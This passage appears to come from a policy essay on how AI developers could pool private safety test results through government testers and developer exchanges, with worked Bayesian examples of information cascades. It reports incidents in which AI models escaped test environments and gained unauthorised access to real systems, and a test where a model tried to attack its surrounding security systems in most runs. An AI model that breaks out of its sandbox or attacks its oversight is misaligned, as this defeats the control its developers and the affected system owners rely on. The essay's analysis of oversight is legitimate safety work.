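OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar behaviour in its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access, and on 30 July it disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported another incident from one of its own tests. By September Anthropic had counted four incidents in tests built by a single outside partner, and a much wider search had found nothing else as serious.

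The cascade model assumes that a developer knows its own test results. Anthropic had the records but had generally reviewed only a sample of them. If each of the three incidents had occurred in just one run, a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had only about a 2% chance of including any of them. A rival's public failure gave Anthropic a reason to check the rest, much as the drug companies in Krieger's study reconsidered their projects after a technically similar project failed.

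Anthropic slowed down after OpenAI did. It paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own tests, and stopped training in its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. By the end of August it had resumed the tests and most of the training.

### Anthropic's argument against a pause

Until the end of August, outsiders would have thought Anthropic was not slowing down. On 14 August it published a 186-page Risk Report, arguing that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary. OpenAI announced its own pause four days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* described the companies as publicly diverging and noted that Anthropic had traditionally been the more cautious.

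Anthropic had some grounds for confidence. OpenAI's models had escaped from a closed environment, whereas in the incidents of 30 July somebody had left an internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes safety work from the spring, when the company froze changes to its training environments for about a month, flagged more than 10% of the environments for faults, and moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

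However, the Risk Report formally covered events only up to 15 July, before OpenAI's disclosure. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubted Anthropic's claim that it would notice serious misbehaviour, because Anthropic had missed its own models' break-ins until OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look for them. Anthropic also cited the recent incidents as a reason for raising its rating of misalignment risk, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

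Some of Anthropic's training was probably still on hold when it published this argument, but it didn't disclose the pause until 31 August. For two weeks, a rival looking for guidance would have thought Anthropic saw no need to slow down, because the rival didn't know about the precautions Anthropic was taking. The delay also suggests that Anthropic didn't pause mainly for publicity, since outsiders couldn't give it credit until the disclosure.

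The Risk Report also disclosed Model 2, which Anthropic doesn't plan to launch. The model is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic's staff use it heavily. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it never means to release, so the lack of a planned launch doesn't necessarily mean that the company cancelled one for safety reasons.

### "Pacing the Frontier"

"Pacing the Frontier", the AI employees' petition for an international framework to slow development, came out on 28 July, a week after OpenAI's disclosure. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and passed 1,200 within a day. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. The signatories did not ask any company to slow down immediately, as Nolan (2026) explains in *More than 1,200 AI workers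 across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some people in the industry credited the petition with the training pauses. The petition can't have caused OpenAI's first restrictions, because OpenAI had said on 21 July that new controls were already slowing its research. The timing fits Anthropic's pause better, but the incidents Anthropic disclosed two days after the petition are a simpler explanation. The petition may have had more effect on what the companies publicised, since both endorsed it within hours and later described their pauses using its word, "pacing".

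Both companies also had reputations to protect because they were preparing to go public. Nolan suggests that they had begun competing to look attentive to safety, while trying not to slow down so much that customers left. Several senior safety staff had also recently left OpenAI, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone if the company hadn't paused. Fear of losing staff usually counts as a reason to keep up with rivals, but here it may have been a reason to slow down.

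Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, welcomed the pauses but told Nolan that the industry needed predictable, verifiable limits instead of ad hoc decisions. One company's temporary pause gives its rivals little assurance about what that company will do next time.

### Astra

OpenAI's next warning was about Astra, a model it did intend to launch. On 6 August it concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, and it published that conclusion the next day. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security requirements.

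Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had informed the administration voluntarily, so the government probably did not force the slowdown. OpenAI had new evidence, and its safety framework already set out what to do about it. This made the evidence harder to ignore, because outsiders could have accused the company of breaking its own rules.

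By 1 September OpenAI was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level. In expert-led tests, the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and built working attacks from them. This was a more serious finding about its capabilities than the August warning, but OpenAI launched Astra two days later because it believed its safeguards were now strong enough.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests for cyber help in tests with jailbreaks, compared with 59% for Sol. It also reported results from a test designed to tempt the models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs without its production safeguards, and Astra never did.

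With a refusal rate of 91.5%, an attacker who made five attempts would have a 36% chance of getting past the model's refusals at least once, assuming the attempts were independent. OpenAI relies on classifiers and monitoring to catch what the model doesn't refuse, so the overall risk also depends on how often those fail.

Astra launched 27 days after the first warning and eight weeks after GPT-5.6's general release. OpenAI hadn't published an earlier launch date, so outsiders can't tell how much of that time was delay. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited group of organisations got the model first and that OpenAI promised it to paying ChatGPT users within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compares this with Anthropic's restriction of Mythos, but that restriction had lasted much longer.

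The warning about Astra doesn't seem to have stopped Anthropic from launching. Fable 5.1 went on general sale on 1 September, the day OpenAI announced the Critical designation, according to *How to Use Claude Mythos* on the website mythos.one. Anthropic must have prepared the launch before it saw the designation, but it had known since 7 August that OpenAI was worried. It may have thought the warning didn't apply to Fable 5.1, which passes high-risk cybersecurity requests to other Claude models.

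### September to December

Calls for restraint continued after Astra's launch. Three days later, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). State lawmakers from New York, Illinois and California urged developers to agree on a joint framework for pacing, according to Senator Scott Wiener's office.

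In October, Anthropic relaxed the kind of restriction it had introduced with Mythos six months earlier. Qualifying security professionals could now apply for one of three levels of access to its most capable models, with fewer blocked requests. This brought Anthropic's approach closer to the tiered access that OpenAI had offered in April.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a pause on general releases of new advanced models. It may have acted on new private evidence, to encourage common rules, or both. This pause is stronger evidence against overwhelming competitive pressure than the earlier pauses, because it applies directly to launches and Astra was already on the market. As of 5 December, it was too early to tell whether any rival would also hold back a model.

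## Pooling private test results through government testing

No information cascade can form if every developer sees all the others' private evidence before deciding. In the six-developer example, developer 6 would have withheld its model if it had seen all six results. Government testers seem well placed to pool this evidence because they examine unreleased models from competing companies. But they can prevent a cascade only if what they learn about one company's model reaches the others before those companies decide whether to release.

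### How much pooling could help

Suppose all six developers test their models and share the results before any of them launches. Four clear results and two alarms would give odds of safety of 4 × 4⁴ / 4², or 64 to 1, which is above the launch threshold of 9 to 1. Three of each would leave the odds at 4 to 1. The developers therefore launch if at least four tests are clear. They would launch 1.7% of the time if the models are dangerous and 90% of the time if they are safe.

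The table compares this with the ordinary cascade and with two arrangements involving a government agency. The agency has one test, which is right 91% of the time, and it publishes the result before anyone launches.

| What each developer can see | Dangerous models launched | Safe models withheld | Average value of a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| its own result and rivals' decisions | 4.8% | 24% | 0.52 |
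| the same, plus the agency's result | 9% | 9% | 0.57 |
| all six developers' results | 1.7% | 9.9% | 0.69 |
| all six results, plus the agency's | 1.0% | 4.6% | 0.74 |

When the agency publishes its result and the developers keep theirs private, dangerous launches become more common than in the ordinary cascade. This is because every developer follows the agency's single test, as they would follow developer 1 if it were better informed. The agency's result is much more useful when developers can weigh it alongside everyone's private evidence.

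### Who tests models and who learns the results

Several arrangements already give outsiders access to a developer's models or evidence.

| Arrangement | What the testers examine | When | Who can learn the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | models from developers that have signed voluntary agreements, and Chinese models | before launch, or after it for Chinese models | the government, the developer, sometimes the public |
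| UK AI Security Institute | frontier models from several companies | before and after launch | the government, the developer, sometimes the public |
| US executive order of June 2026 | closed models with advanced cyber abilities | up to 30 days before trusted partners get access | the government, and developers "as appropriate" |
| OpenAI–Anthropic exercise of 2025 | each other's models | after launch | both companies and the public |
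| Frontier Model Forum | whatever members choose to share | no public timetable | other members |
| Embedded evaluators | one developer's models, from inside the company | during development and launch decisions | the developer, and the public if the evaluators may publish |

CAISI can run tests that rivals usually can't. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let it test models with few or no guardrails, and Google, Microsoft and xAI later did the same. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes the centre's focus as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. One company's result in these areas may be quite informative about another company's model, because the risks depend heavily on general capability.

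The agreements are voluntary, so the centre's coverage depends on which companies sign. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon': White House calls on Meta* that officials were still urging Meta to join in June, when OpenAI and Google were already submitting models.

It is less clear how much the centre may tell anyone else. In June the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new executive order. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the officials worried that people could misuse models such as Mythos and expected CAISI to continue testing internally.

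If there was a pause, it was short or partial. The centre has been renamed, and its NIST page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released on 16 June, after the Journal's report. In July the centre also published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK AI Security Institute. But in a letter of 13 August, the Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) was still asking why officials had blocked reports, and said the centre had stopped publishing findings about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models.

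Both later assessments cover Chinese open-weight models, which any well-equipped developer can download and test. CAISI's evidence about unreleased American models would do more to prevent a cascade, because rivals have no other way to get it.

The British institute's results have sometimes reached rivals through the developers. Anthropic's system card included the institute's unfavourable finding about Mythos 5 and safety research. The institute also ran Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same simulated attack, so outsiders could compare them directly. In the joint assessment of Kimi K3, which Khanna quotes, the testers found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. A developer about to release a similar model could have used that finding.

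A government tester that reports results only to the company it tested does not pool them among rivals, and it may not delay a cascade. Suppose an agency gives every developer in the example a second independent test, as reliable as the first, and reports the result only to that developer. Developer 1 launches only if both its tests are clear, so its launch raises the public odds of safety to 64 to 1. Developer 2 then launches unless it gets two alarms, and its launch raises the odds to about 171 to 1. Even if developer 3 gets two alarms, its odds of safety are still about 10.7 to 1, so it launches. The cascade begins after two launches, just as it did without the agency.

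### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump signed an order on 2 June that set up a separate review of the most capable models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code security, decides which models are strong enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. The developer can also help choose those partners. The order says none of this authorises mandatory licensing.

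A rival would learn little from hearing that a model was "covered", because the label describes the model's cyberattack capabilities and not whether its safeguards are good enough. A launch after a review wouldn't mean that the model had passed, because a developer may launch regardless of what the reviewers think. The order lets agencies share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which could become a form of pooling, but it doesn't require them to tell one company about another's results.

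The order also sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software vulnerabilities and the distribution of patches. The clearinghouse would pool evidence about flaws in browsers, operating systems and other software. Patching those flaws could make a dangerous model less harmful by the time it launched, but rivals wouldn't learn from the clearinghouse how dangerous the model was.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the review framework was complete by the August deadline. On 4 August officials presented it to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that day that only companies that take part will learn the details. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called this "baffling", according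 to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Unnamed sources have described some of its contents. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term clearly. Officials from several offices review each model in a secure environment and log who uses it. They prefer nearly finished models to early ones, which makes the results more relevant to the launch but leaves less time to act on them.

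The framework leaves out open-weight models, whose release nobody can undo. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies they were considering adding these models. Companies with less advanced systems will probably be left out too. A pool with these gaps could reassure its members while leaving out test results that would have warned them.

Even the companies at the August meeting may be unsure of the rules. They could not scan or photograph the document and have been relying largely on memory, according to a second Axios *Scoop* (2026), published in September. Its sources said that it was still unclear who would review the models and that the framework had no process for reporting incidents to the public. Rivals would therefore learn of an incident such as the Hugging Face break-in only if the company or its victim chose to disclose it, or if another law required disclosure.

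On 29 September six companies signed a further agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Audits could make a developer's own test results more trustworthy, but rivals would benefit only if they could read the findings.

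### Sharing between developers

Developers can also exchange evidence without a government. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) lists several ways they could do so: testing one another's models, reporting accidents and near misses to one another, or agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. A rival's tests can reveal problems that a company misses because its own tests have the same blind spots as its training.

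In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends, on the other's models. This gave each company evidence from tests it had not designed, and both published their findings. But the models were already on the market, so the results could inform only later launches. An exchange before launch would be more useful, though it would give a competitor a look at an unreleased product.

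The Frontier Model Forum is a more permanent channel. In 2025 its members were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and that March it announced a voluntary agreement to share information. Felstead found very few public details about how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell whether a member with an alarming result is expected to report it, or whether it would do so before launching. DeepSeek and Moonshot were not members, so the forum could not pool evidence from the Chinese developers whose open-weight releases influenced OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss.

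Evaluators have been embedded at Anthropic since October 2026 and at OpenAI since November. With employee-like access, they could see evidence that matters in a cascade but that rivals cannot infer from a launch, such as an alarm, a postponed launch or a disagreement among staff. What rivals learn depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish and how soon.

An evaluator who tested models at several companies could pool some evidence without publishing anything. If a new test exposed a serious flaw in one company's model, the evaluator could run the same test on another's. The second company would get a better warning without learning where the idea came from. Confidentiality terms might forbid this, so the companies would have to allow it in advance.

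### Why a rival may not believe a warning

Sharing evidence helps only if the other side trusts it. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race* points out that a warning can look like a trick, because a laboratory gains when its rival pauses to work on safety. It calls laboratories' reluctance to act together on even compelling warnings a "hysteresis trap", after the tendency of some systems to stay in their old state after conditions have changed.

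An invented example shows how distrust can keep two laboratories in the trap. A safety project would save each of them a loss of 10 if a danger is real. Each gives up 2 if both take part, but a laboratory that acts alone gives up 7 because it also falls behind. The project is therefore worth doing together when the chance of danger is above 20%, but alone only when that chance is above 70%.

Each laboratory initially puts the probability of danger at 20%, then gets an alarm from a test that is right 80% of the time, which raises its estimate to 50%. Each would gain 3 on average if they acted together, but neither is willing to act first. If they tell each other about their alarms and believe each other, both estimates rise to 80%, which is high enough for either to act alone.

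Now suppose each thinks there is a 50% chance that the other would have reported an alarm whatever its test showed. A reported alarm then multiplies the odds of danger by only 1.5, so their estimates of the probability of danger reach only 60%. Neither acts, although both alarms were genuine. They would act on their own only if each put that chance below 20%.

The early-warning paper concludes that a warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it. It also proposes a simple way to score warnings, based on a published safety case for scheming. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and scheming is when a model secretly works against its developers. To let a rival verify a warning, real companies might have to hand over test tasks, records of what the model did or even access to the model, and they have obvious reasons to refuse.

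This is probably the best argument for a government tester. The tester could check the warning itself and pass on a credible result, so the rival would never need to see the model. It could also address the opposite kind of dishonesty, in which a developer hides alarming test results so that it can launch. An agency that runs its own tests doesn't have to rely on the developer to report them.

### What testers should publish, and when

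A tester could publish detailed results or only a verdict. Suppose an agency runs three independent tests, each right 80% of the time, and announces only whether the model passed.

| Rule for passing | A pass multiplies the odds of safety by | A fail divides them by |
|---|---|---|
| all three tests clear | 64 | 2.0 |
| at least two clear | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| at least one clear | 2.0 | 64 |

A pass can provide as much evidence as three clear tests or much less than one, depending on the rule for combining results, so a rival that doesn't know the rule can't interpret it. Even under the majority rule, the verdict doesn't show whether the results were unanimous. A developer that starts from odds of 4 to 1 and whose own test raised an alarm should launch if all three pooled results were clear, but withhold if one of them was an alarm.

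The June order's secret threshold makes this problem worse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors.

Detailed results would also let a developer judge whether a finding applies to its own model. The tester doesn't need to publish the questions or the attacks that worked. CAISI included private benchmarks in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro and still published its conclusions.

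Test results can affect only developers that have not yet launched. Even if the six developers had shared each result as soon as they got it, the first three would have launched before there were enough alarms to stop them.

A review period could let the agency pool more results before anyone launches. If six developers submit models at random times over 90 days, a 30-day review of one model overlaps on average with reviews of nearly three others. The agency would often have fresh evidence about several rivals at once. It could tell each developer the total number of clears and alarms without saying whose they were, although people might guess in such a small industry.

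In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a longer lag between building a capability and showing it makes a firm more tempted to break an agreed slowdown, because the firm can gain a larger lead before its rival can respond. A secret review that delayed launches could lengthen that lag. If the agency shared its findings during the review, rivals would learn about the capability sooner.

Redaction weakens a report most when readers can't see it. Suppose the published version leaves out half of all alarms. A report without an alarm then multiplies the odds of safety by 0.9 / 0.6, or 1.5, instead of 4, because an alarm may have been left out. If the tester marks every omission and leaves out clears as often as alarms, a visible clear again multiplies the odds by 4, and a marked omission leaves them unchanged.

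Common tests make results easier to compare, but they can also lead every developer to make the same mistake. If all six developers adopted the same test and it erred on every model at once, their pooled results would be no more informative than a single result. Dangerous models would then get through 20% of the time instead of 1.7%. CAISI's remit includes helping industry develop voluntary standards and measurement methods, so it could unintentionally encourage developers to adopt the same test. Developers could reduce the risk by running one common test for comparison and using their own methods for everything else.

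### Objections to pooling

**Competition law may discourage developers from cooperating.** Regulators normally object when competitors agree to limit output, divide up customers or exchange commercially sensitive information. Felstead argues that fear of an antitrust case can deter cooperation on safety, even when that fear has little legal basis. Anthropic asked for official guidance on the subject in 2024. That year the US authorities withdrew guidelines, in force since 2000, that recognised that consumers can benefit when competitors collaborate.

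The legal risk probably depends on what the companies share. An agreement to pause launches limits output directly, while an exchange of test results leaves each company free to make its own launch decisions. Test results can still reveal a launch date or a product's strengths. An agency could collect the results and pass on only the safety findings, which would keep rivals from discussing their plans with each other. Felstead also proposes new laws modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. Such a law would give developers more certainty than an agency's informal assurance.

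**Openness could help attackers and speed up the race.** Some findings are too dangerous to publish, such as a working method for breaking into a common operating system. In a letter published by his office, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, accepts the need to protect national security but argues that open findings help other researchers and developers (*Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). A tester could publish the severity of a flaw at once and the details after developers had fixed it.

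The race is harder to deal with. According to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reliable information about rivals can calm the early part of a race and then set off a sprint at the end. A company that learns its rival is close to a decisive system may deploy an unsafe one first, because it expects to lose everything otherwise. The paper proposes sharing the prize as well as the information. If companies don't share the prize, testers could still report dangers while withholding which company is ahead and when it plans to launch. That would help less if the danger itself showed how capable the model was.

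**Governments have their own interests.** CAISI's remit includes defending American technology against foreign regulation as well as testing it. Its leadership has also been unstable. Officials pushed out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, after four days as director, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months.

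An agency in this position might be lenient with American models, and developers that take part voluntarily can leave if they dislike the results. Rivals would then have reason to give the agency's judgment less weight when it clears a model. They might also dismiss an alarm about Claude as political, because the administration had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in a dispute over military use.

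Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues for establishing the centre in law and describes several parts of the administration competing for control of AI policy. The Federation of American Scientists proposes using government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors. These centres don't depend on developers' money, but agencies would still make the final decision, and an extra assessor would add time. Testers in two countries would be harder to influence than testers in one, as long as the British and American institutes didn't simply adopt each other's methods.

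**Developers may test less if they can read everyone else's results.** In the example, the sixth test raises the average value of each developer's decision from 0.65 to 0.69, a gain of about 0.25 for all six together but only 0.04 for the developer that runs it. If the test cost 0.1, that developer would rather rely on the other five results. The agency could solve this by showing pooled results only to developers that had contributed their own.

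**Pooling evidence does not remove competitive pressure.** With all six results public, each launch in the example is worth −7. A developer that would lose more than 7 by withholding after a rival's launch would still launch, despite knowing the danger. Pooling would work better if the companies saw the results before the first launch, when none had a rival to catch up with.
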